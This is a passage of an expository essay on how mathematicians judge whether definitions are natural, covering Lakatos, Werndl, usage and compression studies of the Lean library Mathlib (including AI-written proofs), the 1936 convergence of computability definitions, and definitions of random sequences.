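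More recently, philosophers have disagreed about whether to define explanation in terms of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accounts that do so "epistemic". It names Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2021) and Frans and Van Kerkhove (2023) among their defenders and cites a 2025 critique by Chudnoff and De Toffoli. On the rival "ontic" view, an explanation tracks objective dependence relations between mathematical facts.

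*Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice* (2025) raises a problem for the ontic view. Mathematicians often want a simpler or "more conceptual" proof of a theorem they have already proved. If the old proof correctly identified the facts from which the theorem follows, it is unclear what a new one could add to the explanation. An epistemic account can easily answer that the new proof helps people understand, but it makes explanation depend on the reader. The choice between the two views also affects definitions. On the ontic view the divisibility definition was better even before anybody noticed, while on an epistemic view it may be better for number theorists and worse for schoolchildren.

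### Definitions that come from proofs

Steiner and Lange judge finished proofs, while the philosopher Imre Lakatos, in a 1976 book written as a classroom dialogue, examined how definitions change while people are still looking for a proof. His main example is Euler's conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for any polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

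One response is to insist that the frame isn't a real polyhedron. Lakatos called this monster-barring and thought it a poor move. It narrows the definition without examining the proof, so it doesn't show whether the conjecture holds for the solids that remain. It is better to find the step of the proof that fails for the frame and write the missing condition into the definition. Lakatos called the result a proof-generated definition. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, observes that Lakatos never said exactly what the term means, and reconstructs it as a definition that people need in order to prove a specific conjecture they regard as valuable.

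Uniform convergence is a clear case. The conjecture that a limit of continuous functions is always continuous is false. The functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1 are all continuous, but as n grows they approach a function that is 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where it is 1.

Trying to prove the conjecture shows what goes wrong. Continuity of f at x requires f(x) and f(y) to be close whenever y is close enough to x. The natural proof gets from f(x) to f(y) in three steps: from f(x) to fₙ(x), from fₙ(x) to fₙ(y), and from fₙ(y) to f(y). The middle step is small because fₙ is continuous. The outer steps are small only if a single n is large enough for x and every nearby y. Pointwise convergence guarantees a suitable n for each point separately, and this n may grow without limit from point to point, as it does for xⁿ near 1. Uniform convergence requires one n to work for all points, which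 completes the proof.

Lakatos also cited Carathéodory's definition of a measurable set, which looks complicated and unmotivated. Paul Halmos wrote in his textbook that the definition's greatest justification is its complete success in proving a theorem about extending measures. Lakatos concluded that it doesn't matter at all whether the definition is intuitive.

The proof needs uniform convergence, but the limit can be continuous without it. For example, the functions xⁿ − x²ⁿ approach 0 at every point between 0 and 1, so their limit is continuous. They do not converge uniformly, since each reaches ¼ somewhere.

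### Three other justifications from ergodic theory

Werndl argues that proof-generation is only one of several reasonable ways to justify a definition. Her evidence comes from how papers and textbooks justify the main definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, which grew out of the physics of gases. The systems studied in ergodic theory consist of a set of possible states, probabilities for sets of states, and a rule that carries each state to the next and preserves the probabilities.

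Some definitions are justified because they express an informal idea that helps people describe the natural world. Werndl calls this natural-world-justification, and her best example is Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. To define it, mathematicians divide a system's states into finitely many cells, record which cell the system occupies at each step, and calculate the average information the record yields per step. The entropy is the least upper bound of these averages over all such divisions. A system that models endless tosses of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per step, and one that models rolls of a fair six-sided die has about 2.58 bits.

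The same definition is also the only proof-generated one on Werndl's list. Two systems are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the labelling of their states and events of probability zero. In the 1950s mathematicians suspected that systems of an important class could have the same spectrum, a standard basis for comparison, without being isomorphic, but nobody could prove it. Kolmogorov's work supplied the proof. Isomorphic systems have the same entropy, but the coin and the die have different entropies despite having the same spectrum, so they are not isomorphic.

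Werndl calls a definition condition-justified when it is equivalent, in a natural way, to a condition that mathematicians already valued. Her example is weak mixing. A system is weakly mixing if, as n grows, being in one set of states now becomes almost independent of being in another set n steps later, except for values of n so rare that their share of all values tends to zero. Eberhard Hopf arrived at weak mixing in 1932 from a different question.

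A system is ergodic if its states cannot be divided into two parts, each with positive probability, that its rule keeps separate. Hopf asked when two copies of a system, run side by side, form an ergodic system. They do exactly when the system is weakly mixing. Repeatedly turning a circle by an irrational fraction of a full turn is ergodic but not weakly mixing, because two points that turn together always stay the same distance apart, so pairs that start close never mix with pairs that start far apart. Halmos took Hopf's equivalence as a sign that weak mixing is more than "an analytic artificiality".

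The last of Werndl's categories, redundancy-justification, applies when a definition removes an unnecessary condition from an accepted one. A Bernoulli system is one isomorphic to a series of independent trials, such as rolls of a die. For continuous-time systems, the obvious definition requires that observing the system at regular intervals gives a Bernoulli system, whatever the interval. Donald Ornstein began with this definition and then proved that checking a single interval, of length 1, is enough. The shorter definition is easier to use in proofs, while the longer one makes the idea clearer, and Werndl thinks the choice depends on the purpose.

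People make mistakes when they misjudge which kind of justification a definition has. Ornstein also gave a condition-justified definition of discrete-time Bernoulli systems. It requires a division of the states into cells such that the cells the system occupies at different times are independent, and the record of those cells is detailed enough to recover all the events that have probabilities. Berkovitz, Frigg and Kronz argued in 2006 that the definition captures an intuitive idea of randomness, but their argument drew only on the independence requirement. Werndl replies with a rule that shuffles the points of a cube horizontally without changing their height. The rule meets the independence requirement, but the system is not even ergodic because points at different heights never mix.

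Werndl also claims that all of these justifications are common in mathematics from the twentieth century onwards. She bases this on her general knowledge of the subject, and her detailed evidence comes from one field. But she finds other justifications even in the areas Lakatos drew on. For example, in measure theory, which includes Carathéodory's definition, many textbooks leave a condition out of their definitions of the basic collections of sets because it follows from the others.

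### What thirteen mathematicians said

Werndl found that authors usually leave their justifications for definitions implicit, so published work is an incomplete guide to their reasons. For *Definitions in practice* (2023), Coumans and Consoli interviewed thirteen mathematicians with doctorates, recruited through Dutch universities. Their fields ranged from number theory to mathematical statistics, and their experience from under ten years to over forty. The Zoom interviews lasted between 56 minutes and almost two hours. The interviewer used a flexible guide with questions about the last definition the person had made, what had guided the process, and examples of good and bad definitions. Coumans and Consoli conducted the interviews in three batches so that they could adjust the questions, and then sorted the transcripts by theme.

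The interviewees said that some definitions only abbreviate a long expression, while others capture what a set of examples has in common. For example, a single definition of the real numbers showed that several different constructions had produced the same structure. Definitions also give proofs a precise starting point, and one interviewee thought that rigour matters more in definitions than in proofs, where hand-waving does less harm. In the interviewees' view, definitions help people communicate, and help them think by letting them group many details under a name and ignore them until they matter.

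Factors outside mathematics also shaped definitions. One interviewee gave a number in a lemma its own definition after a referee's comments, partly to make the paper's story clearer. Another spent an afternoon searching dictionaries for a good name, and credited the name with part of the concept's success. A third initially defined a concept in a way that depended on arbitrary choices, later found a version that didn't, and spread the results over two publications, describing this as a way to "sell" the work. Several adapted the wording and level of detail to their intended readers.

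Lakatos's back-and-forth between proofs and counterexamples was not prominent in the answers. Several interviewees described an orderly path from problem to concept to definition to polished wording, though one described trying out a definition, proving things about it, and changing it to make the proofs easier. Coumans and Consoli caution that interviews record how people experience and rationalise their work, which may differ from what they actually do. Thirteen interviews are also too few to establish how common these practices are.

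### Disagreement and definitions tuned to their proofs

Some preferences in the interviews also conflict with the explanation test. One mathematician preferred the school definition of "prime" on constructive grounds, because one can list and check all the divisors of a whole number, whereas the divisibility definition refers to infinitely many products. This is a good reason, but it is unrelated to which proofs explain. Another said that very abstract definitions lead to short, elegant proofs but are bad for generating intuition. If we equate explanation with understanding, the most elegant proofs and the most explanatory ones may therefore come from different definitions.

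Balacheff (2014), in *Bridging knowing and proving in mathematics*, warns that people may find it even harder to agree on whether a proof explains than on whether it is rigorous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Wagner's proposal that mathematicians agree so widely about validity because they can settle a dispute by formalising the disputed steps. There is no comparable procedure for settling whether a proof explains. *On the depth of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* lists several things that might count as explanatory insight, including intuitive axioms, a compelling narrative, a picture and a constructive argument, and a proof can have some of these and lack others.

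Even experts can disagree about which proof of a theorem is natural. Tappenden notes that many number theorists regard the proof of quadratic reciprocity through the division of the circle as particularly natural. Gauss, who used circle division in one of his own proofs, preferred a more direct argument and complained in 1808 that other proofs came from "sources much too remote". Tappenden suggests that Gauss might have changed his mind had he seen later research. If so, judgements of naturalness depend partly on what people know at the time, which makes them least reliable for new definitions.

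Definitions that people tailor to their own proofs are a separate problem. Suppose someone calls a sequence of functions "nicely convergent" if it approaches a continuous limit. The limit of a nicely convergent sequence is then continuous, and the proof is immediate and depends on the defining property. Replacing "continuous" with "differentiable" even yields another theorem, so the proof survives a kind of deformation, but it doesn't explain anything. Spivak's remark about trivial theorems would fit this case too, except that nothing significant follows from it.

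The charge does not apply to uniform convergence, which was designed for the argument about continuity but also supports other theorems. For example, if continuous functions converge uniformly on an interval from a to b, their integrals converge to the integral of the limit. The case for Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is stronger. The original argument needed only the fact that isomorphic systems have equal entropy. In 1970 Ornstein proved the converse for discrete-time Bernoulli systems, that those with equal entropy are isomorphic. The definition did not guarantee this result, and Ornstein had not introduced the definition.

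## Later use and attempts to measure it

Ornstein used Kolmogorov's definition of entropy to classify Bernoulli systems, a result that Kolmogorov had not built into the definition. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the logician Gottlob Frege wrote that a definition must prove itself by this kind of fruitfulness, and that it is worthless if mathematicians could leave it out without creating a gap in any proof.

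Taken literally, this standard excludes every eliminable definition. Frege explained what he meant by picturing concepts as regions of a plane. A definition that only lists characteristics, such as that of a square as a rectangle with equal sides, marks out the overlap of regions whose borders are already known. More fruitful definitions draw new borders. His example was the continuity of a function at a point, which requires that for every tolerance, however small, there is a distance from the point within which the function's value differs from its value at the point by less than that tolerance. Nobody can tell in advance everything that follows from such a definition. Frege said the consequences are contained in the definition as plants are contained in seeds, not as beams are contained in a house.

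Frege's picture describes fruitful definitions well, but it can't be used to pick them out, since a pointless definition can also combine "for every" and "there is". In lecture notes of 1914, Frege stressed that a definition is logically a dispensable abbreviation, which leaves room for fruitfulness to depend on what people manage to find.

In an essay published in 1977, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed fruitfulness among five values that guide scientists' choices between theories, along with accuracy, consistency, scope and simplicity. He called a theory fruitful if it reveals new phenomena or unnoticed relations among known ones. He thought two scientists could share all five values and still choose differently. He also remarked that scientists are drawn to theories that promise successes because they know their choice will affect their careers. Mathematicians have the same incentive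 when they choose which definitions to work with, so a definition that people expect to be fruitful may attract the work that makes it fruitful.

In 1999 the philosopher Daniel Nolan asked whether fertility, his word for fruitfulness, is a virtue in its own right. The question arises because a flawed theory can also keep researchers busy for years. Nolan argued that what people value in fertile theories comes down to other virtues they already recognise. Nobody has to believe a definition, so usefulness looks like a more direct merit in a definition than in a theory. But later use is only evidence that a definition is natural, since people may also use it for convenience or because everyone else does.

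### Compression

The simplest benefit of a definition is that it saves writing. Suppose a 40-symbol expression occurs 25 times in a text, and the author gives it a one-symbol name. Stating the definition takes 41 symbols, one for the name and 40 for the expression, and each use of the name saves 39, so the total saving is 25 × 39 − 41 = 934 symbols. If the expression occurs only once, naming it makes the text 2 symbols longer. In general, naming an expression of L symbols that occurs u times saves u(L − 1) − (L + 1) symbols.

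This calculation identifies some empty definitions. For example, defining "tidy" pairs of primes makes the text longer, because only one statement uses the term. But the calculation does not measure whether a definition groups things sensibly. If an author repeats the same bundle of unrelated technical conditions in 25 lemmas, naming the bundle saves as much text as naming a natural concept with an equally long definition.

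Savings grow much faster when definitions build on one another. If one name stands for a pair of symbols, a second name for two copies of the first, and so on, then ten definitions of three symbols each can name a string of 1,024 symbols. Decimal notation works similarly, with "10" for ten ones and "100" for ten tens. In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that this layering distinguishes the mathematics people value from the far larger number of valid deductions that nobody cares about.

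They tested the idea on Mathlib, the large community library of formally checked mathematics in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. They used a version from October 2025 with about 464,000 elements, including definitions, lemmas and theorems, and measured three quantities:

- The wrapped length of an element is the number of tokens in its source text.
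- Its unwrapped length is the number of primitive terms left after replacing every name with what it stands for, all the way down.
- Its depth is the longest chain of references from the element to the primitives.

The median wrapped length, the length of an entry as people write it, stayed between roughly 50 and 120 tokens at almost every depth, while the unwrapped length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest element, a result in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms. The enormous savings in length therefore come from the layering.

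Aksenov and colleagues compared this pattern with two simplified models of mathematics as strings of symbols. A few well-placed names make exponentially longer strings expressible if the order of symbols doesn't matter, but a similar number gives only a proportional gain if it does. Mathlib resembles the first model, which they take as a sign that valued mathematics occupies a thin region where a few names make much longer strings expressible.

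Their measurements are less informative about definitions in particular. When they counted only definition-like elements as names, leaving out lemmas and theorems, they found little compression. A definition therefore seems to save little without theorems about it. They mention filters, which bring many theorems about limits into one framework, as an example of high compression, but they consider it an open problem to identify which elements produce the compression.

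Compression is also an unreliable guide to interest. Aksenov and colleagues propose that a theorem with a short statement and a long proof is a candidate for being interesting, and then give a counterexample. Let k be an enormous number with a short description, and consider the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. The statement is short and any proof must have length at least about √k, yet few people would find the theorem interesting for any particular k. They propose giving credit to elements that other high-scoring elements depend on, much as Google's PageRank ranks a web page by the pages that link to it, which makes the measure depend on use again.

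### Counting uses in Mathlib

Mathlib makes such counting possible because Lean records everything a proof depends on. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted 308,129 declarations and 8.4 million links between them from a February 2026 version. The second most used declaration, with 69,580 uses, is the rule that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem, a classic result about finding a number from its remainders, is not among the top 100. Lean inserted about three-quarters of the links automatically. Li and colleagues conclude that a high count measures technical utility more than mathematical depth.

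This conclusion fits theorems better than definitions. The most used declarations also include the definitions of a category, a real number and a topological space, which few mathematicians would call unimportant. A theorem can be the goal of a piece of work even if it is never used for anything else, but a definition serves no purpose unless someone uses it.

Even when a definition is used often, it can be unclear what the count supports. Asher and Pellegrino (2026) note in *Lean Census* that Mathlib constructs the real numbers from Cauchy sequences, which are sequences whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. But outside a few files, the library uses the real numbers only through results such as completeness, so its contributors could replace the construction. Thousands of uses of the real numbers therefore support the concept, but they don't favour Cauchy sequences over cuts in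 the rationals.

In the preprint *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) compared usage with what mathematicians single out. Mathlib files often begin with a list of their main results and definitions, so Gangloff treated inclusion in this list as a sign of value. Two further signs for theorems were inclusion in any of four curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems, and having a name in the documentation, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

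Gangloff computed two kinds of features. Some are available as soon as a theorem is proved, such as the length of the statement, the ratio of proof length to statement length, and the height of the chain of results beneath the theorem. Others measure how much later results use the theorem. Gangloff fitted a statistical model that weights these features, using some files to fit it and others to test it. The scores below give the probability that the model ranks an item that mathematicians singled out above one that they didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Theorems are compared only with others in the same area of mathematics.

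| What mathematicians singled out | Features known at the start | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems listed as main results (3,205) | 0.783 | 0.581 |
| Theorems on curated lists | 0.833 | 0.630 |
| Theorems with a name (1,684) | 0.830 | 0.634 |
| Main definitions (2,735 of 43,306) | 0.609 | 0.677 |

Later use scores above chance for theorems, but adding it to the other features changed their scores by at most 0.003, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. For definitions, by contrast, later use is the better predictor. A model trained on theorems scored only 0.522 on definitions, barely better than guessing. Gangloff writes that mathematicians value theorems "for what they contain" and definitions "for what they enable".

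The study also tested whether a definition's form could predict its later use. Gangloff took the 7,577 definitions that existed in Mathlib on 1 July 2024 and tried to predict which would be among the most used tenth in a 2026 version. Once the model included how much each definition was used in July 2024, the features of form did not improve its predictions. This agrees with Frege's remark that the consequences of a good definition can't be foreseen, and with Tappenden's conclusion that form alone doesn't show whether a definition is artificial. A different set of formal features might do better.

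A score of 0.677 is modest, since later use ranks about one pair in three in the wrong order. The result may also be partly circular. Contributors who call a definition "main" have probably built the rest of their file on it, so some of the association may reflect how people write files rather than a judgement that later events confirmed. The study would be more convincing if the people judging the definitions had not used them.

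### How Mathlib's contributors choose a definition

Counts cover only the definitions that survived, but contributors to Mathlib often have to choose between candidates before anyone has used them. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, describe a cycle in which a contributor writes a definition, tries to prove the standard theorems about it, finds where the proofs become awkward, and revises the definition. They advise people to start with some definition soon, because its faults are hard to see without experiment, and to expect to replace it.

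They give the example of graphs. A graph consists of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. In Lean, every object belongs to exactly one type, and users must explicitly convert an object to use it as a member of another type. Around 2020, Mathlib's contributors defined a simple graph as a type of vertices together with a relation that says which vertices are adjacent. This is close to a textbook definition, and it worked well until people had to prove things about subgraphs.

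To apply a theorem about graphs to a subgraph, a user had to turn the subgraph's smaller set of vertices into a new type. Proofs in graph theory constantly delete, merge and add vertices, so a single proof could produce a series of graphs on different types, with conversions between them. Gusakov and colleagues conclude that a graph should instead have a set of vertices inside a larger, fixed type, so that deleting a vertex changes the set but not the type. Users then have to show that adjacent vertices belong to the set, although Lean can often do this automatically. By May 2025 Mathlib had a definition of this kind for multigraphs, in which several edges may join the same two vertices.

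On paper the two definitions are almost equally good. The newer one is better because of the way Lean handles types, so this is a judgement about how well a definition fits its tool as well as its subject. The episode also shows a weakness in usage counts, which can keep rising whether or not a definition is the best one available. For years, nearly everyone who proved a theorem about simple graphs in Mathlib used the older definition because it was the one the library had, and each new theorem made that definition harder to replace.

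### Machine-written proofs

All of these counts assume that using a definition takes effort. A mathematician has to learn somebody else's definition before building on it and could have spent the time on something else, so each use reflects a decision. This assumption no longer holds because AI systems can now write proofs in very large quantities. OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics contains 524 projects and about 26 million lines of Lean, while Mathlib has about 2.4 million lines. The average project has about 50,000 lines, so one person's decision to start a project may result in thousands of uses of a definition.

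Machine-written proofs also name and reuse intermediate claims differently. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared about 143,000 proofs from Mathlib with about 26,000 from 96 randomly chosen projects in OpenAI's library. Within a Lean proof, an author can state an intermediate claim, prove it once and then refer to it by name. Aryal expanded every such claim, looked for repeated pieces, and calculated how much shorter each expanded proof would be if every repeated piece worth naming were named, using the same rule for what is worth naming as in the 40-symbol example. Aryal then calculated how much of that shortening the author's own claims had achieved.

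Mathlib's proofs achieved 73% of it and those by OpenAI's systems 31%. Part of the gap comes from automated tactics, which write long, repetitive stretches of proof that no author could shorten by naming a step. In proofs without such tactics, the figures were 86% and 55%. The proofs by OpenAI's systems also contained many intermediate claims that did not shorten them, and 40% of these proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

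Aryal points out that Mathlib is a demanding standard because its reviewers polish its proofs. Two human research projects, written for particular theorems, achieved 61% overall, though they were close to Mathlib, at 82%, on proofs without automation. The measure also detects only exact repetition, so it misses a general lemma that an author applies to several different cases, and this is often what makes a lemma valuable. It bears on definitions only indirectly, by showing that these systems often fail to name things they use repeatedly.

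Asher and Pellegrino studied reuse across whole libraries. They compared four AI-generated Lean libraries with Mathlib and two other libraries in which people review every contribution. In the AI-generated libraries, 14% to 37% of declarations were marked private, so no other file could use them, compared with 1% to 4% in the human-written ones. The AI-generated libraries also had more claims proved inside a single theorem's proof, where nothing else can refer to them, averaging 0.81 to 3.22 per theorem compared with 0.21 to 0.64.

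The evidence on reuse is mixed. In two of the AI-generated libraries, Atlas and CSLib Frontier, declarations that the library uses exactly once make up 61% and 51% of the text, compared with 31% in Mathlib. But the other two AI-generated libraries, at 37% and 42%, are close to the two smaller human-written libraries, at 36% and 43%. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs contains about as many inline claims as some of the AI-generated libraries, so a library's purpose matters too. Asher and Pellegrino caution that six libraries are too few to establish the effect of authorship, and that Mathlib's contributors have had years to tidy it.

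Machine-written proofs can distort usage counts in both directions. They inflate the count for any definition in the statement of a problem given to an AI system, because the system will refer to it as often as the proof requires. They deflate the count for useful intermediate concepts, which stay unnamed inside long proofs or hidden in private declarations. Long chains of lemmas that each serve only the next one also complicate the counts, since nearly every lemma has a use but none has been useful to anyone else.

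Some of this is easy to correct. Someone could count projects instead of references, or ignore declarations that have only one use. The information that came from people's choices is harder to recover, and the definitions people use in the problems they set may be a better source for it. Easier proofs could also help people choose definitions. If people test a definition of a graph by proving the standard theorems about graphs, an AI system could do this for several candidates and report where each becomes awkward. This would test how convenient a definition is for known theorems, but would give little information about uses that nobody has thought of yet.

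### Delay, fashion and small circles

Some limits of the test are unrelated to machines. Later use takes time, as it did with the Legendre symbol, and if Gangloff's finding holds more widely, nobody can shorten the wait by inspecting the definition. Lack of use is strong evidence against a definition only when many people knew about it, had problems it might have helped with, and used something else instead. In a field with a few dozen researchers, these conditions can take a very long time to arise.

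Fashion affects use as well, because people can only use what they have noticed, and one of Coumans and Consoli's interviewees believed that a good name helps. Gangloff's preprint has related evidence about theorems. In 4,244 papers, it compared the results that later papers cited by number with the results they did not cite. Presentation, measured by whether authors stated a result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem, a proposition or a lemma, predicted citation with a score of 0.625. Content, measured by the results' features and a language model's rating, scored 0.601. Authors usually know which of their results matter, so presentation partly reflects merit. But Gangloff also notes that many readers read only the introduction, so a good result in a later section may go unread.

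Counts are also misleading when all the users belong to one group. In a small research programme, every paper may build on the same definition because the authors are colleagues or because each paper continues the last, so the count rises although nobody outside the group has found the definition useful. The counts taken from Lean libraries by Li and colleagues and by Asher and Pellegrino have the same problem, since they don't distinguish references by a definition's own author from references by others.

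Asking who used a definition and for what is more informative. *Theory Building in Geometry Education* (2021), a study of how to teach proof to 12- to 15-year-olds, takes from Tappenden the point that a natural definition turns up in different parts of mathematics, especially unexpected ones. A reader can check this without counting anything. Groupoids meet the condition because crystallographers, who had no stake in the success of category theory, used them. A definition does not meet it if only its inventors use it, on the problems they invented it for, however many papers they write.

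## Independent rediscovery and equivalent definitions

People sometimes work out a definition for themselves, rather than learning it from others, and then find that others already have it. In *Mathematical Reality*, a post on the group blog n-Category Café, Corfield (2008) quotes the mathematician John Baez, who describes a natural concept as one that people "bump up against" in the course of doing mathematics, and an artificial concept as one they could make up for fun but would never need to study. Baez adds that the contact has to be unexpected. Corfield also quotes Alain Connes, who compared mathematicians with walkers who set out from different places and, if they walk long enough, reach the same well-known towns.

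Agreement of this kind is evidence only if the people involved did not take the definition from one another or from a common source. Somebody also has to prove that the definitions are equivalent, since definitions that sound alike may cover different things. The proof should take some work, because trivial equivalents are always available. For example, "n is even" and "n + 1 is odd" describe the same numbers, but nobody would count them as two discoveries.

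Logicians call the phenomenon confluence. Chen (2026), in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*, uses the word both for separate attempts that give equivalent results and for a single concept with many definitions that look very different. One person can establish the second kind, so it doesn't depend on whether researchers knew of each other's work. For example, the set theorists Kanamori and Magidor took the many equivalent definitions of weakly compact cardinals, a type of very large infinite number, as good evidence that the concept is natural.

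### How much agreement is worth

A calculation with assumed numbers shows why separate origins matter. Suppose two researchers independently try to define the same vague notion. If a natural definition exists, each finds it with probability 0.5 and otherwise picks at random from 20 other candidates. If none exists, each picks at random from the 20.

If a natural definition exists, both researchers find it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Both miss it with probability 0.25 as well, and they then pick the same candidate one time in 20, which adds 0.0125. They therefore agree with probability of about 0.26. If no natural definition exists, they agree with probability 0.05. Agreement is about five times as likely if a natural definition exists, so someone who started with even odds should be about 84% confident that one exists after seeing the researchers agree.

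Now suppose the researchers had the same teacher, and there is a 50% chance that both adopt the teacher's favourite definition. They then agree with probability 0.63 if a natural definition exists and 0.525 if none does. The ratio of these probabilities falls from five to 1.2, and confidence that a natural definition exists falls from 84% to 55%.

| Assumptions | Agreement if a natural definition exists | Agreement if none exists | Ratio |
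|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate researchers, 20 candidates | 0.26 | 0.05 | 5.3 |
| Three separate researchers, 20 candidates | 0.125 | 0.0025 | 50 |
| Two researchers, 10% chance that both copy a teacher | 0.34 | 0.145 | 2.3 |
| Two researchers, 50% chance that both copy a teacher | 0.63 | 0.525 | 1.2 |
| Two separate researchers, 5 candidates | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

A third researcher who independently reaches the same definition strengthens the evidence about tenfold, while even a small chance that someone copied weakens it by more than half. Agreement is also weak evidence when the researchers had few options. The general pattern holds under different assumptions, though the exact figures change.

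### The definitions of computability in 1936

The best-known case of agreement concerns mechanical methods of calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is "effective" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions that a person could follow with paper and pencil, reaching the result in finitely many steps and without insight. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described the main problem of mathematical logic as finding such a method for deciding whether a formula of first-order logic is provable. Anyone who found the method could have presented it without defining "method" in general, but proving that there is none required an exact definition.

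Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, proposed a definition of effective calculability based on λ-definability, which he had developed with his student Stephen Kleene. In Church's notation, λx[M] is the function that turns x into M, and applying it to N means replacing x with N throughout M. The formula λab.a(a(b)), which applies a function twice, represents the number 2, and λab.a(a(a(b))) represents 3. The formula λnab.a(n(a, b)) adds 1. Applying it to 2 gives λab.a(2(a, b)), which reduces to 3 because 2(a, b) reduces to a(a(b)). A function of positive whole numbers is λ-definable if some formula yields all its values in this way.

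Few people would guess that such substitutions can carry out every calculation. In 1932 Church had almost convinced himself that no formula could subtract 1, until Kleene found one. Kleene went on to find a formula for every calculable function he tried, and Church began to suspect that every calculable function had one.

The logician Kurt Gödel called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church offered to prove that λ-definability included any definition Gödel might propose that seemed even partly satisfactory. In lectures at Princeton in 1934, Gödel defined the general recursive functions, partly following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. A function is general recursive if a finite set of equations determines each of its values and one can derive those values by substituting numbers for variables and replacing equals with equals. For example, if S(x) means x + 1, the equations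 f(x, 1) = S(x) and f(x, S(y)) = S(f(x, y)) define addition, so f(3, 2) = S(f(3, 1)) = S(S(3)) = 5. Church and Kleene then proved that the general recursive functions are exactly the λ-definable ones.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, began with a person calculating by hand. He argued that such a person can take in only a limited number of squares of paper at once, can be in only finitely many relevant states of mind, and changes at most one symbol in each elementary operation. A machine with finitely many internal conditions that reads one square of a tape at a time can therefore do the same work. While preparing the paper, Turing learned of Church's proposal and added an appendix outlining a proof that the two notions are equivalent, though "very differently defined".

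Post (1936), in *Finite Combinatory Processes*, described a worker who moves along an endless row of boxes, marking and erasing them according to numbered directions. Post represented a number n by marking the first n boxes to the right of the starting point. To add 1, the worker needs four directions:

1. Move right.
2. If the box is marked, return to direction 1; if not, go to direction 3.
3. Mark the box.
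4. Stop.

This is almost the same device as Turing's. The journal's editor noted that Post had written the paper entirely independently of Turing's.

Mathematicians prove two such definitions equivalent by showing that each kind of calculation can simulate the other. A λ-formula is a string of symbols with mechanical rules for rewriting it, so a Turing machine can apply the rules on its tape. In the other direction, a single number can encode the machine's tape contents, the square it is reading and its internal state. A simple function turns the number for one step into the number for the next, and a λ-formula can repeat that function until the machine has finished.

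In 1952, Kleene called the equivalence of such different notions a strong indication that the class of functions is fundamental. Robin Gandy, Turing's student, later named this the "argument by confluence". Logicians have added other equivalent definitions, including Markov algorithms and register machines.

### How separate the origins were

Not all of these definitions were reached independently. Church credits Kleene with a share in λ-definability, the main features of the version of recursiveness that Church used, and most of the proof that the two are equivalent. Gödel presented his definition in Princeton, where Church and Kleene worked. These connections only partly weaken the evidence from the definitions' equivalence, because Gödel distrusted Church's proposal and had no wish to copy it. He wasn't even convinced that his own definition covered every possible recursion.

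Post worked independently of Turing but not of Church, whose paper he had read. He wrote that he expected his formulation to be equivalent to recursiveness. Turing provides the clearest evidence of independent rediscovery, since he had his definition before he learned of Church's. All three had read Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness and were working on closely related questions. This common source weakens the evidence less than a shared teacher would, because the questions did not determine the form of the answer.

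Later definitions add less support for the thesis, because anyone who designed a model of computation after 1936 knew which class of functions it was supposed to produce and could adjust the model until it did. Weaker definitions did not count against the thesis, since Church, in a 1935 abstract that Chen quotes, claimed only that other plausible definitions turn out to be equivalent to recursiveness or weaker. Nobody has found a reasonable definition that covers more functions, which is more impressive than the agreement among later definitions.

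Agreement also cannot show that the definitions capture the intended informal notion, because equivalent definitions are either all right or all wrong. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error, and Elliott Mendelson allowed that all the definitions might describe something related to effective calculability but not identical with it. Logicians had already seen one plausible candidate, the primitive recursive functions, fail. Introduced in 1923, these are roughly the functions that a program can calculate using only loops whose length it fixes before starting them. In 1928, Ackermann described a calculable function that grows too fast to be one of them.

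A direct argument from what a human calculator can do is needed to rule out an error shared by all the equivalent definitions, and Turing gave one. The equivalence of λ-definability and recursiveness had not convinced Gödel, who accepted Church's thesis only after he saw Turing's analysis. In 1946 he said that Turing's notion was important largely because it did not depend on the choice of formalism. So the equivalences are good evidence that the class of functions is natural, and Turing's analysis gives the reason to identify it with the effectively calculable functions.

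Post objected to Church calling the proposal a definition, because this "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". He regarded it as a working hypothesis that might become a natural law with further success.

### Random sequences and their rival definitions

Algorithmic randomness is a harder case because some of its definitions agree and others don't. Every run of a thousand fair coin tosses is equally likely, yet a run that alternates between 0 and 1 doesn't look random. In the 1960s and 1970s, mathematicians tried to define which infinite sequences of 0s and 1s are random. Three of their approaches each exclude a sequence that has 0 in every even place and is otherwise irregular.

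- **Statistical tests.** Per Martin-Löf defined a test as a computable way of listing, for each n, strings that together have probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if, for every n, it begins with one of the listed strings. One test lists the strings of length 2n with 0 in every even place, and the example fails it. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test.
- **Incompressibility.** A sequence is random if no program much shorter than n digits can print its first n digits, for any n. To print the first 2n digits of the example, a program needs only the n digits in odd places and a short instruction, so the saving grows without limit. The exact definition allows a fixed shortfall and bans programs that are the beginning of another program.
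- **Betting.** A sequence is random if no gambler who bets on its digits at fair odds can win without limit. In the example, a gambler who stakes everything on 0 at each even place has multiplied the starting capital by 2ⁿ after 2n digits.

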